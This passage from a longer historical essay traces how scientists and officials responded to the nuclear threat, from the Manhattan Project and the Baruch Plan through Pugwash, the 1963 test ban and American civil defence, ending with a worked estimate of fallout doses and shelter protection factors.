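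Wellerstein's account casts doubt on the role Belfield gives to the Einstein letter, but Belfield's broader claim still holds, because other worried scientists did what the letter failed to do. The figure of a decade is a guess. A peacetime Congress might well have refused to spend $2 billion on an unproven weapon, but physicists in several countries already understood the principle, and one of their governments might have paid. The action was certainly irreversible, because even if the United States had closed its factories in 1945, every government would still have known that the bomb worked.

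### What they could have known

The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1939. The German Army took over uranium research on the day Germany invaded Poland, and Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes Heisenberg, the group's leading physicist, describing its task as examining "the possibilities of the technical exploitation of atomic energy". Looking back, Popp and colleagues think that Germany could never have made a uranium bomb during the war, but that a determined programme begun by about mid-1940 would have had a small chance of producing a few plutonium bombs. Nobody in New York or Birmingham could have known that no such programme existed. Even a small chance of Hitler holding the only atomic bombs justified spending a great deal of money to guard against it, and Belfield himself says the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning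 given what they knew at the time.

By 1942 the scientists could have known more about Germany's progress. Peierls had been reading German physics journals and was reassured that leading scientists were still publishing on ordinary subjects, which they would hardly have had time for in a crash programme. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs surveyed recent German papers and again saw little to alarm them. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, adds that British intelligence knew that summer that Germany was sending its heavy water to scattered laboratories, a sign of research at an early stage.

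None of this was proof, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, warned after examining a surprisingly elementary German paper in March 1944 that it might be a deliberate deception. But Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never studied the German journals systematically, which a few physicists could have done for a tiny fraction of the project's cost. Starting the programme was defensible on the evidence of 1942, but it was a mistake to spend $2 billion on a race without making a serious, continuing effort to find out whether Germany was racing too, or deciding what to do if it wasn't.

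### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos early in 1944. In his *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saying over dinner that March that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat also inferred from how long the work was taking, even with American resources, that Germany could hardly be ahead. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave. Security officers confronted his superior with a dossier accusing Rotblat of spying. Rotblat discredited it, but they made him promise not to tell colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

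Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a more complicated account of Rotblat's departure from his biographer, Andrew Brown. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, and the British, who were quarrelling with Groves over foreign scientists, had their own reasons for wanting him to leave. Brown argues that they partly pushed him out. Rotblat's objection could still have been sincere.

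Almost everyone else stayed. Rotblat says the most common reason they gave him was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. The possibility of using the bomb against Germany was also a reason to continue. According to Time's *Historical Notes*, Groves later said that on 30 December 1944, with the Allies stalled in the Battle of the Bulge, Roosevelt was ready to use the bomb on Germany if necessary. But many of the scientists had joined to build a deterrent, and using the bomb to win the war was a different purpose, one they never had to agree to.

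Rotblat's departure did not slow the work. Forty years later he wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

### Two late appeals

In June 1945 Szilard and several colleagues at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. Their Franck Report came too late, because on 1 June a committee advising President Truman had recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. The committee's scientific advisers, who included Oppenheimer and Fermi, then considered a demonstration but could not think of one likely to end the war.

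Szilard tried again in July with a petition to Truman. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he first asked the president not to use the bomb, then only to publish the surrender terms and give Japan a chance to accept them. The seventy scientists who signed the final version warned that if rival powers acquired the bomb without control, cities everywhere would be in danger of sudden destruction. At the Oak Ridge uranium plant, military authorities stopped the petition from circulating, saying it revealed that a usable bomb existed. The petition went through army channels, and Groves held it until 1 August, five days before Hiroshima. Belfield mistakenly blames James Byrnes, the secretary of state, for keeping it from Truman.

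Belfield advises experts not to give up their power too easily. A reader replied that the scientists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Both points fit the record. The US government needed physicists in 1941, but less so by July 1945, when it had the bombs. The scientists had also helped create the secrecy that silenced them. Wellerstein traces the wartime secrecy system back to the publication checks that Szilard's campaign began in 1939 to keep knowledge from Hitler. Physicists had expected the checks to be temporary, but the resulting system later prevented Rotblat from telling his colleagues his reasons for leaving.

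### The missile gap

In 1957 American experts made a similar mistake about the Soviet Union. That autumn, soon after the Soviets tested a missile that could reach the United States and launched the satellite Sputnik, a government panel warned that America was falling behind. Air Force and CIA analysts predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred missiles by 1961 at the latest, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

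Belfield takes his account from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. Ellsberg and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live to collect it. In 1961 a new secret estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, against about forty American ones. The Soviets could have built many more but had chosen not to, so the analysts had misjudged Soviet intentions as well as the number of missiles. The United States continued its build-up despite the new estimate.

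These two cases do not show that people usually overestimate their rivals, because Belfield picked them as cautionary tales. When a reader objected, he agreed that they could not establish a pattern. He also gives an example of people underestimating a rival. American officials thought the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949.

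## The atomic scientists' campaign for world government, 1945 to 1963

The scientists sent their wartime petitions through secret channels, and the petitions changed nothing. Once the bomb was public knowledge, its makers could speak openly, and within three months of Hiroshima they were lobbying Congress and talking on the radio. Einstein said in 1946 that "Mankind's destiny is being decided today, now, this moment" (Drueding 2004, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*). This was an avertive belief, meaning that the scientists thought people could still prevent the catastrophe they foresaw. They were working to prevent it, whereas Miller's followers had hoped their prediction would come true.

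The atomic scientists wanted civilians to run atomic energy in the United States and an international authority to control it everywhere. Many also wanted a world government. They won civilian control within a year, but never got the international authority or the world government.

### The argument of *One World or None*

The Federation of American Scientists, a new lobbying group led by people who had built the bomb, set out the case in *One World or None*, a one-dollar paperback published in early 1946 that sold 100,000 copies. Time's review, *World War III Preview*, summarised the opening chapters. One bomb exploding above Gramercy Park in Manhattan would kill 300,000 people. General Henry Arnold, the wartime head of the Army Air Forces, calculated that American bombers could have done all their damage to Japan in a single day with atomic bombs costing $200 million. Louis Ridenour, a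 radar expert, explained why even elaborate defences would let many bombs through, and thought a few would be enough. Edward Condon, another physicist, warned that enemy agents could hide bombs in advance, even under the counter of a candy store, and that stopping them would take a police state stricter than any in history.

The United States could not keep the weapon to itself either. Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that almost any industrial nation could start making bombs in about five years, because there was no essential secret to steal. The basic physics was public, and Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work.

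Einstein thought that if every great power would soon have bombs and none could defend against them, only abolishing war would make anyone safe. Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* quotes his view that war was inevitable as long as powerful sovereign nations existed. In his essay for the book, he saw "only one way out", a supranational organisation that would make it impossible for any country to wage war.

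The technical chapters held up well. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, within the five years Seitz and Bethe had predicted. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, was still writing in 1948 that Soviet industry was to American industry as an oxcart is to an automobile. The public gave his forecasts the most weight because it assumed he had the most secret information.

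The political predictions held up less well. In the Federation of American Scientists' 2007 introduction, *Revisiting One World or None*, Ivan Oelrich noted that none of the contributors foresaw the Cold War. They imagined wary great powers in shifting alliances, as before 1914, and expected the fear of retaliation to restrain these powers much less than it seems to have done.

In the last step of his argument, Einstein assumed that rival nations with atomic bombs would sooner or later use them on each other. In the 77 years since the first Soviet test, they haven't. This is strong evidence that war was not imminent, because at a risk of 10% a year, the chance of getting through 77 years without one would be about 1 in 3,300. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance would be about 46%, so the record is also compatible with a risk too high for nations to run indefinitely.

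### Civilian control

The campaign began with a fight over the U.S. War Department's May–Johnson bill of October 1945. The bill would have given a part-time commission custody of uranium ores, atomic plants and technical information, along with broad powers over nuclear research and the power to suppress any information it chose. A security breach could have brought ten years in prison, or thirty if it was intended to harm the country.

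The bill allowed soldiers to run the commission but did not require it. Drueding explains that scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge were the most hostile to the bill because they had worked under the tightest wartime secrecy. They also thought it would wreck any chance of an international agreement. Howard Curtis of Oak Ridge said that a foreign scientist who read the bill would conclude that the Americans were preparing to bomb his country.

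By the end of October, people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found a national federation. Only six of its 23 delegates that November were 35 or older. Three eminent senior colleagues, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, had publicly endorsed the bill, but the younger scientists lobbied against it. Their protests made Congress reopen hearings it had closed after one day, and by December the bill was effectively dead.

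Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill became law in August 1946 and put atomic energy under a civilian commission. The McMahon Act was the movement's clearest victory. It was worth winning whether or not civilisation was about to end, because a democracy has reason to want civilians in charge of its most destructive weapons. But Congress had tightened the secrecy rules after news of a Soviet spy ring broke in February, and the new commission mainly made bombs. In *Fallout* (1998), the historian Paul Boyer credits the act with only "the appearance of civilian control".

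Winning civilian control also took up the scientists' time. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Barton Bernstein's judgement that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy and thought into civilian control than into examining their government's plans for international control.

Other groups took the message to the public. Eugene Rabinowitch, a Chicago scientist, edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* from its first issue in December 1945. Einstein chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money. In *The Real Problem Is in the Hearts of Men*, he explained the committee's appeal for a nationwide campaign to teach people "a new type of thinking". The National Committee for Atomic Information sponsored a nine-minute animated film, also called *One World or None*. According to the National Film Preservation Foundation, the film showed the devastation a bomb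 would cause in the United States and then presented world cooperation as the only defence.

### A plan to own the world's uranium

In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced the most detailed plan for international control, meaning a global authority with power to own, inspect or license a dangerous technology. Oppenheimer drafted most of it. He and his colleagues thought inspection alone would never be enough, because plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Inspectors at a national plant would have to guess what its government intended.

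The Acheson–Lilienthal plan avoided this problem by forbidding nations to do dangerous work at all. A United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own every uranium mine and refinery and run every plant that could make bomb material. If inspectors found a government running such a plant, they would have proof of a violation without having to guess the plant's purpose.

The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, its rivals could seize those on theirs and start making bombs too, so nobody would gain a decisive lead. Nations could still operate power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" by mixing it with another form of the same element. The plan wrongly assumed that this would make the fuel useless for weapons. The United States would hand over information first, then plants, and finally bombs,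 but the plan set no date for it to stop making new ones. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the scheme relied on openness instead of immediate punishment, and therefore depended on Soviet cooperation.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and changed the plan. He opened on 14 June 1946 by telling the delegates that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later Andrei Gromyko put forward a Soviet plan.

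| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | UN authority owns them | Private firms may run them, under UN inspection or licence | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Handover in the last stage | Disposal once controls are working | Destruction within three months |
| Penalty for cheating | No automatic penalty; other nations have plants of their own | Swift and certain punishment, possibly atomic attack | Whatever each country's own law provides |
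| Security Council veto | Not a central issue | No veto on atomic matters | Veto stays |

### Why Moscow refused

Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game. The Americans held bombs, working factories and long-range bombers. The Soviets' two cards were Washington's ignorance of how far their research had got and of how much uranium they had. Baruch was asking them to show both cards, after which the Americans would decide whether to go on playing. A survey of Soviet atomic plants would also have given the US Air Force a list of targets.

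Gromyko wanted nations to ban atomic weapons first and consider how to enforce the ban afterwards, according to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy. Under his plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs without knowing whether anyone else was building them.

Baruch and Gromyko argued hardest about the veto, although it was the least important issue in dispute. As Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, a Security Council vote could neither prevent the others from going to war over it nor force them to.

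The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes telegrams between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the autumn of 1946. Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for its silence on inspection, and Stalin let him propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Stalin nonetheless continued the crash programme to build a bomb that he had ordered in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council.

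Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any version of the plan could have passed, though many of the scientists blamed Baruch. Stalin would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington as a threat to the survival of his state. American support was also weak. Officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe, and most expected to keep their monopoly for many years. By mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think agreement would have needed a very different world, perhaps one in which Stalin had died in late 1945 and his successors had accepted a junior place beside the United States. They concede that historians know much less about the Soviet side, and Gromyko's remark is a recollection made long afterwards. Still, each of these obstacles seems large enough to have defeated a better plan than Baruch's.

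The plan was therefore very unlikely to succeed, but neither country lost much by trying, because both continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks. By 1950 Szilard was complaining, in *Can We Have International Control of Atomic Energy?*, that American delegates at the UN "keep on playing their gramophone records". The commission closed in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took on much weaker "partial measures". Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws lessons for AI from this history. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

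### World government

Some scientists had never thought a treaty on atomic energy would be enough, since a nation that kept its army could always break it. Four men at Oak Ridge believed that every nation must give up its power to declare war and keep armies, according to Inkstick, an online magazine about security. They wrote to 154 leaders in science, politics and culture, most of them American or British, to ask whether to create a world government at once or let the UN grow into one. More than 100 replied.

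World government had support well beyond the atomic scientists. In June 1949 members of the House of Representatives introduced a resolution that would have made it a fundamental aim of American foreign policy to develop the UN into a world federation. It eventually had 111 sponsors, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, but Congress never passed it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Korean War began in June 1950, and several state legislatures withdrew their endorsements of world government.

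Rabinowitch had warned early on that world government could not arrive in time. If other nations would have bombs in about five years, as the campaign itself estimated, a remedy that required Stalin to give up his army by then could not have worked. The Franck Report of June 1945, which Rabinowitch largely wrote, had already argued that nations could agree to bar a nuclear arms race even without an authority able to abolish war. Such an agreement was hard to reach, as Baruch and Gromyko showed, but it would have required much less of governments.

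American officials thought the campaigners naive, and some suspected they were security risks. The diplomat George Kennan reported in 1946 that politically they were "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". The Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin, and the FBI gathered more than 1,500 pages on Einstein. A congressional committee called Condon one of the weakest links in atomic security. It never proved anything, but suspicion followed him for the rest of his career. Drueding describes how scientists with left-wing connections struggled to get the security clearances they needed for their work, and how the movement began to police its own statements. By 1950 political trouble and lack of money had nearly shut the movement down.

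### Frightening people on purpose

The campaigners commonly tried to frighten the public, reasoning that frightened people would demand international control. The chemist Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate, began an article in *Collier's* in January 1946 with "I write this to frighten you." Boyer quotes the office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advising a speaker, "Scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background." A Chicago radio programme that year described a ruined city that troops had closed for good, with the dead still unburied. *Reader's Digest* imagined an atomic explosion that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing, some crushed in the panic.

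Several people told the scientists at the time that appealing to fear wouldn't work. Niels Bohr wanted more emphasis on what nations could gain by cooperating. The critic Lewis Mumford thought audiences would stop listening. Lilienthal, who by then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1947 that Americans had heard almost nothing but horror stories for two years and that fear "can never be depended upon to produce good".

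Boyer thinks events proved the doubters right. In January 1950, a few months after the Soviet test, Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, and most Americans supported him. They had learned from the scientists that atomic bombs were terrible and concluded that the United States needed more of them than any other country. Rabinowitch came to much the same view in the *Bulletin* in January 1951. He wrote that the public was "half-educated" because it understood the bomb's power but not that diplomacy offered the best escape, and that scientists had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred".

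This is a serious charge, and one of the campaign's leaders accepted it. But the campaign was already losing strength in 1947, and by 1950 Americans had new things to fear, including a Soviet bomb and soon a war in Korea, which would have frightened them even without Urey's warnings. Boyer himself says that fear swept the country spontaneously after Hiroshima, and that the scientists also lost influence because of Soviet policy and anti-communist hysteria. He shows that the public heard the scientists and later wanted more weapons, but he doesn't show that the first caused the second.

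Fear also seems to have worked better later. Boyer credits public alarm about radioactive fallout with a crucial part in the test ban of 1963. Fear may have been less effective earlier because someone who feared a Soviet attack in 1950 could hope that more American bombs would prevent it, while a parent who feared radioactive milk in 1960 knew that making bigger bombs meant testing them. In a later dispute about climate change, the journalist David Roberts argued that laboratory studies of frightening messages measure short-term reactions, whereas a society may need a period of fear before it acts. Slate's *What Good Is Fear?* (2017), which quotes him, draws evidence from the nuclear age, and the two campaigns suggest that he could be right about some dangers and wrong about others.

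### The case for attacking first

A reader could accept almost everything in *One World or None* and still prefer preventive war to world government. If the Soviets would soon have the bomb, and war between sovereign nations was inevitable, the safest time to fight was before they had it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, General Arnold, who wrote one of the book's chapters, was among those who favoured using force to keep the bomb from the Soviets. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

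The philosopher Bertrand Russell, long known as a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war as part of a plan for world peace. Scholars dispute how far he went. One listener remembered him telling an audience that only an American nuclear attack, before the Soviets had their own bomb, could prevent a much worse war later. Russell may have meant the threat as a way to force Moscow into an agreement, but such a threat is dangerous even if nobody wants to carry it out, because the other side may refuse. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, was blunter. According to his 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, he said in 1950 that if people proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

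The American public was tired of war, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack on the Soviet Union would violate the country's principles. Others wrongly expected the American atomic monopoly to last a long time, so they saw no need to hurry. The United States also had too few weapons, with only about seven bombs at the end of 1946. In January of that year, military planners who did not know the size of the stockpile had drawn up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 bombs.

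Singer warned that people who think everything is at stake will justify almost anything, and the calls for preventive war are the clearest example in this history. Their advocates could not have known that the Cold War would end without a nuclear exchange, but they knew that their plan was certain to kill great numbers of people to prevent a war they only expected, and that nobody could undo the attack if they were wrong.

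### Pugwash and the test ban

Within a few years Russell was working with both Soviet sympathisers and anti-communists. In 1955 he issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. Ten others had signed it, including Einstein, just before he died. In it, they asked people to stop looking for steps that would bring their own side victory, "for there no longer are such steps" (text from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). They also called for a conference of scientists from both sides of the Cold War.

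*The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001) describes the meeting that followed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Rotblat, a physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1944, signed the manifesto and helped to organise the meeting. Cyrus Eaton, an Ohio businessman, offered to pay for it if it took place in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met there, including Americans, Soviets and a Chinese physicist. Rotblat had thought they would probably quarrel, but they agreed on most of the agenda and decided to keep meeting.

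The Pugwash conferences still aimed to abolish war, but in practice their members worked on limited treaties. They met in private and spoke only for themselves, so they could discuss ideas that official delegates could not. Many people in the West took them for Soviet dupes, and the Soviet government did try to use them. In 1960 it invited Pugwash to join a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed this as obvious propaganda and won the argument. Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group and had formally presented the invitation, then took him aside and thanked him for defeating it. The story comes from Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, but it is a good sign that people on both sides valued the channel. It cost little and would have been worth having even if nuclear war had never been likely.

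The most promising limited treaty was a ban on nuclear tests. In 1954 radioactive fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll hit a Japanese fishing boat and its 23 crew. Rotblat worked out from the fallout that the bomb had an extra stage, which made it produce an exceptional amount of radioactive fallout. The US authorities were trying to conceal this. Scientists then warned that strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, was spreading around the world and getting into milk and babies' teeth. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling, another signatory of the manifesto, gave the UN a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground.

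Historians disagree about how much credit the campaigners deserve. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, argues that public pressure made governments accept limits they would not have chosen. There is some evidence that the scientists also influenced the negotiations directly. At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic instruments to detect underground tests, and that December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept a few of them on Soviet soil. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow in addition to the instruments, so the treaty did not ban underground tests.

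Sceptics think the leaders had enough reasons of their own to agree to the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, a ban would make it harder for other countries to develop bombs, and the superpowers could still test underground. The terms of the treaty fit both explanations. It stopped the tests that contaminated milk, which had upset the public most, and allowed the tests that weapons designers most needed. Pressure from scientists and parents probably helped end testing in the atmosphere, but it did not slow the arms race much. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

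Supporters had expected more from the treaty. Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy*, recalls that people welcomed it as the first step towards ridding the world of nuclear weapons. Even I. F. Stone, a sceptical left-wing journalist, wrote that "Peace has broken out." Public campaigning then faded for more than a decade. With the tests out of sight, most people no longer had a daily reason to think about the bomb. Still, children had less strontium-90 in their bones, a benefit that did not depend on any belief about the end of civilisation.

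### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin* outlived most of the movement, largely because of the clock on its cover. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, the wife of a Manhattan Project physicist, designed it in 1947. Midnight stood for catastrophe, and she set the clock at seven minutes to midnight because it looked good. Rabinowitch moved it to three minutes after the Soviet test of 1949 and to two in 1953, after both superpowers had tested hydrogen devices. After the test ban, he moved it back to twelve minutes to midnight. The people who set the clock now also consider climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence.

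The Doomsday Clock is easy to understand, but no outcome could show that a setting was wrong, because nobody has said what probability of disaster a minute represents or over what period. The *Bulletin* set it to 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, as the Cold War ended, the furthest it has ever been. In January 2026 the *Bulletin* set it to 85 seconds, the closest ever.

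## Civil defence against nuclear war, 1950 to 1994

The atomic scientists told the public there was no defence against the bomb. The officials who ran American civil defence mostly agreed that they could not save a city centre, but they thought they could save millions of people farther away. Over 44 years they tried school drills, evacuation, fallout shelters and then evacuation again. Congress never fully funded any of these plans.

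### School desks and highways

President Truman at first left civil defence to states and cities. In January 1948 a government commission predicted that the Soviet Union could not build an atomic bomb before 1953, but the Soviets tested one in 1949. By the end of 1950 Chinese troops were driving UN forces back in Korea. *American Civil Defense 1945–1984* (Blanchard, 1985) reports that some people in Washington even speculated about a Soviet attack on the United States. Truman set up the Federal Civil Defense Administration in December 1950.

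The new agency asked Congress for $403 million in its first year, including $250 million for shelters, and received $31.8 million. Its officials could not say what the shelter money would buy or how many lives it might save. Its director, Millard Caldwell, had guessed that protecting everyone would cost $300 billion, and opponents argued that spending a few million was foolish if adequate protection cost that much.

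The remaining option was advice, which cost little. In the 1951 film *Duck and Cover*, a cartoon turtle named Bert taught schoolchildren to drop and shield themselves. The advice made sense for anyone far enough from the explosion, though people still laugh at the film. The flash arrives at once, but the blast takes about twenty seconds to travel five miles, which is long enough to get away from a window. In February 2013 a meteor exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of several hundred thousand tons of TNT, and flying glass injured many people. A teacher who saw the flash ordered her 44 pupils under their desks. The glass cut her badly but missed all the children.

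Sheltering under a desk could not protect a child close to the explosion, and hydrogen bombs greatly enlarged the area where it was no help. After the Soviets tested a hydrogen device in 1953, Val Peterson, President Eisenhower's civil-defence chief, planned to evacuate cities when an attack was on its way instead of trying to protect people inside them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014) quotes him telling city residents in 1955 that they could "stay and die, or move out and survive."

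The Bikini Atoll test of 1954 had already undermined the evacuation plan. It contaminated 7,000 square miles downwind (Yoshpe, *Our Missing Shield*, 1981). Evacuees on the roads would have been in the open when the fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosion, came down. Under one official plan, they would have dug trenches beside the highways and covered them with tar paper.

### The Gaither Report

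By 1957 the civil-defence agency had changed its mind and wanted $32 billion for shelters. Eisenhower asked a panel under H. Rowan Gaither to study the idea. The panel wrongly warned that the Soviet Union would soon lead in missiles. The Joint Committee on Defense Production published the panel's secret report in *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976).

The panel considered an attack that landed 2,500 megatons, equivalent to 2.5 billion tons of TNT, on American cities and bases. Without shelters, about half the population would be casualties. Fallout shelters for everyone would cost about $25 billion and prevent nearly half of those casualties. Adding blast shelters, strong enough to withstand a nearby explosion, would cost another $20–30 billion and might cut casualties to about 10% of the population.

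The panel recommended only the fallout shelters. People have to be inside a blast shelter before the bomb explodes, and missiles would leave them little time. Those who survived the blast would usually have one to five hours to reach a fallout shelter. The panel still gave shelters a lower priority than protecting American bombers and missiles, since preventing a war would save more people than any shelter. It also warned that from the 1970s an attack might kill nearly everyone in the cities, even those in blast shelters.

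Eisenhower and his advisers debated the plan in January 1958, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*. Leo Hoegh, Peterson's successor, said shelters would cost about $125 a person, the price of a year's car insurance, and might save 50 million people. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought shelters would weaken the country's offensive spirit and alarm its allies. Vice President Richard Nixon supposed that 40 million Americans would die with shelters and 60 million without them, and said the United States would be finished either way. Eisenhower saw no use in talking about recovery after 100 million casualties. The council accepted fallout shelters in principle, asked for more studies and declined to build the system.

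### Herman Kahn's reply

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, thought it was a serious mistake to treat every nuclear war as the end of the world. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he set out a range of "tragic but distinguishable" outcomes, from 2 million deaths and an economic recovery in one year to 160 million deaths and a recovery that took a century. A war that killed 40 million people instead of 60 million would still be a horror, but 20 million more people would be alive. Someone who regards both wars as the end of the world has no reason to take even the cheap precautions that might save those 20 million.

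Kahn feared a "cataclysm" by 2000, perhaps as early as 1965, according to the extracts in Wohlstetter (2010), *Herman Kahn*. He also noted that the Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt in six years. In *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities* (1958), he proposed a first programme of about $500 million, rather than insisting on tens of billions from the start.

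Kahn was right that the lives of those 20 million people mattered whether or not the United States survived as a functioning society, which was Nixon's concern. Kahn's recovery times are much harder to believe. The Soviets rebuilt with factories that the Germans had never reached and wartime supplies from their allies. Survivors of a nuclear war might have neither. A Cato Institute paper argues that strategists greatly understated the damage such a war would do to a complex industrial society. If fuel, medicine and transport all failed together, many people saved by shelters could die later.

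### Kennedy's shelters

In May 1961 President Kennedy told Congress that civil defence could not deter an attack but would be insurance against an irrational or accidental one. On 25 July, during a crisis over Berlin, he told Americans on television that families outside the blast and fire could survive if they had shelter. Congress gave him the full $207.6 million he asked for, the first time it had fully funded a civil defence request.

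The speech frightened people into arranging their own protection. Forty manufacturers were soon selling home shelters, some for more than $4,000, about a year's income for a typical American. A man near Chicago told *Time* that he would mount a machine gun at the hatch of his shelter to keep his neighbours out. Kennedy regretted having caused this reaction, and his officials concentrated on finding public shelter in existing buildings.

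By Kennedy's death in November 1963, officials had located 110 million shelter spaces, enough for more than half of Americans. But owners had approved only 70 million for immediate use, and officials had stocked only 14 million with food, water and other supplies. Private shelters were much rarer. By one estimate, there were 200,000 in 1965, or one for every 266 households.

Yoshpe's figures up to 1969 and Blanchard's for 1983 show that Congress seldom agreed with the people running the programme. The figures here leave out some smaller requests.

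| Fiscal year | Main plan | Requested ($ million) | Granted ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Find and build shelters | 403.0 | 31.8 |
| 1955 | Evacuate cities | 85.7 | 48.0 |
| 1962 | Mark and stock fallout shelters | 207.6 | 207.6 |
| 1963 | Subsidise new shelters | 695.0 | 113.0 |
| 1969 | Keep up existing shelters | 77.3 | 60.5 |
| 1983 | Evacuate cities in a crisis | 252.0 | 147.8 |

Funding shrank as soon as the Berlin crisis passed. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 revived interest for about a year. Officials relaxed the standards for public shelters so that more buildings would qualify, and in September 1963 the House passed a bill to subsidise new ones. But Albert Thomas, who controlled civil-defence funding in the House, said, "We're not building any fallout shelters, period." In March 1964 a Senate subcommittee shelved the bill because President Johnson would not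 say that he wanted it.

The war in Vietnam then took money and attention away from civil defence. American strategists were also coming to accept mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither superpower would attack if both were sure to suffer unbearable losses. Protecting the population fitted badly with this policy, which relied on people being vulnerable. In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit their defences against missiles.

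### What a shelter could do

A bomb that explodes near the ground sucks up soil, and radioactive material condenses onto it. Sullivan, Hulburt and colleagues (1979), in *Civil Defense Needs of High-Risk Areas of the United States*, describe particles like grains of salt or sand that fall back to earth over the following hours. These particles give off gamma rays, which can pass through a wooden wall but not through thick earth or concrete. A shelter's protection factor is the number by which it divides the dose.

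Suppose that fallout delivers 1,000 roentgens, a unit of gamma-ray exposure, per hour one hour after the explosion. The rate then falls roughly as time to the power −1.2:

rate after t hours = 1,000 × t^(−1.2)

Each time the number of hours multiplies by seven, the rate falls to about a tenth. It is about 100 roentgens an hour after seven hours and about 10 after 49. Adding up the rate between hour 1 and hour 49 gives the total dose for those two days:

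dose = 1,000 × (1 − 49^(−0.2)) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2,700 roentgens

A dose of about 450 roentgens over a short period kills roughly half the people who receive no treatment, so anyone who stayed in the open would die. A protection factor of 40, the standard American officials chose for public shelters, would reduce the dose to about 70 roentgens, which would probably cause no serious illness at the time but would raise the risk of cancer later. A wooden house with a factor of 3 would let in about 900 roentgens, enough to kill almost everyone inside.

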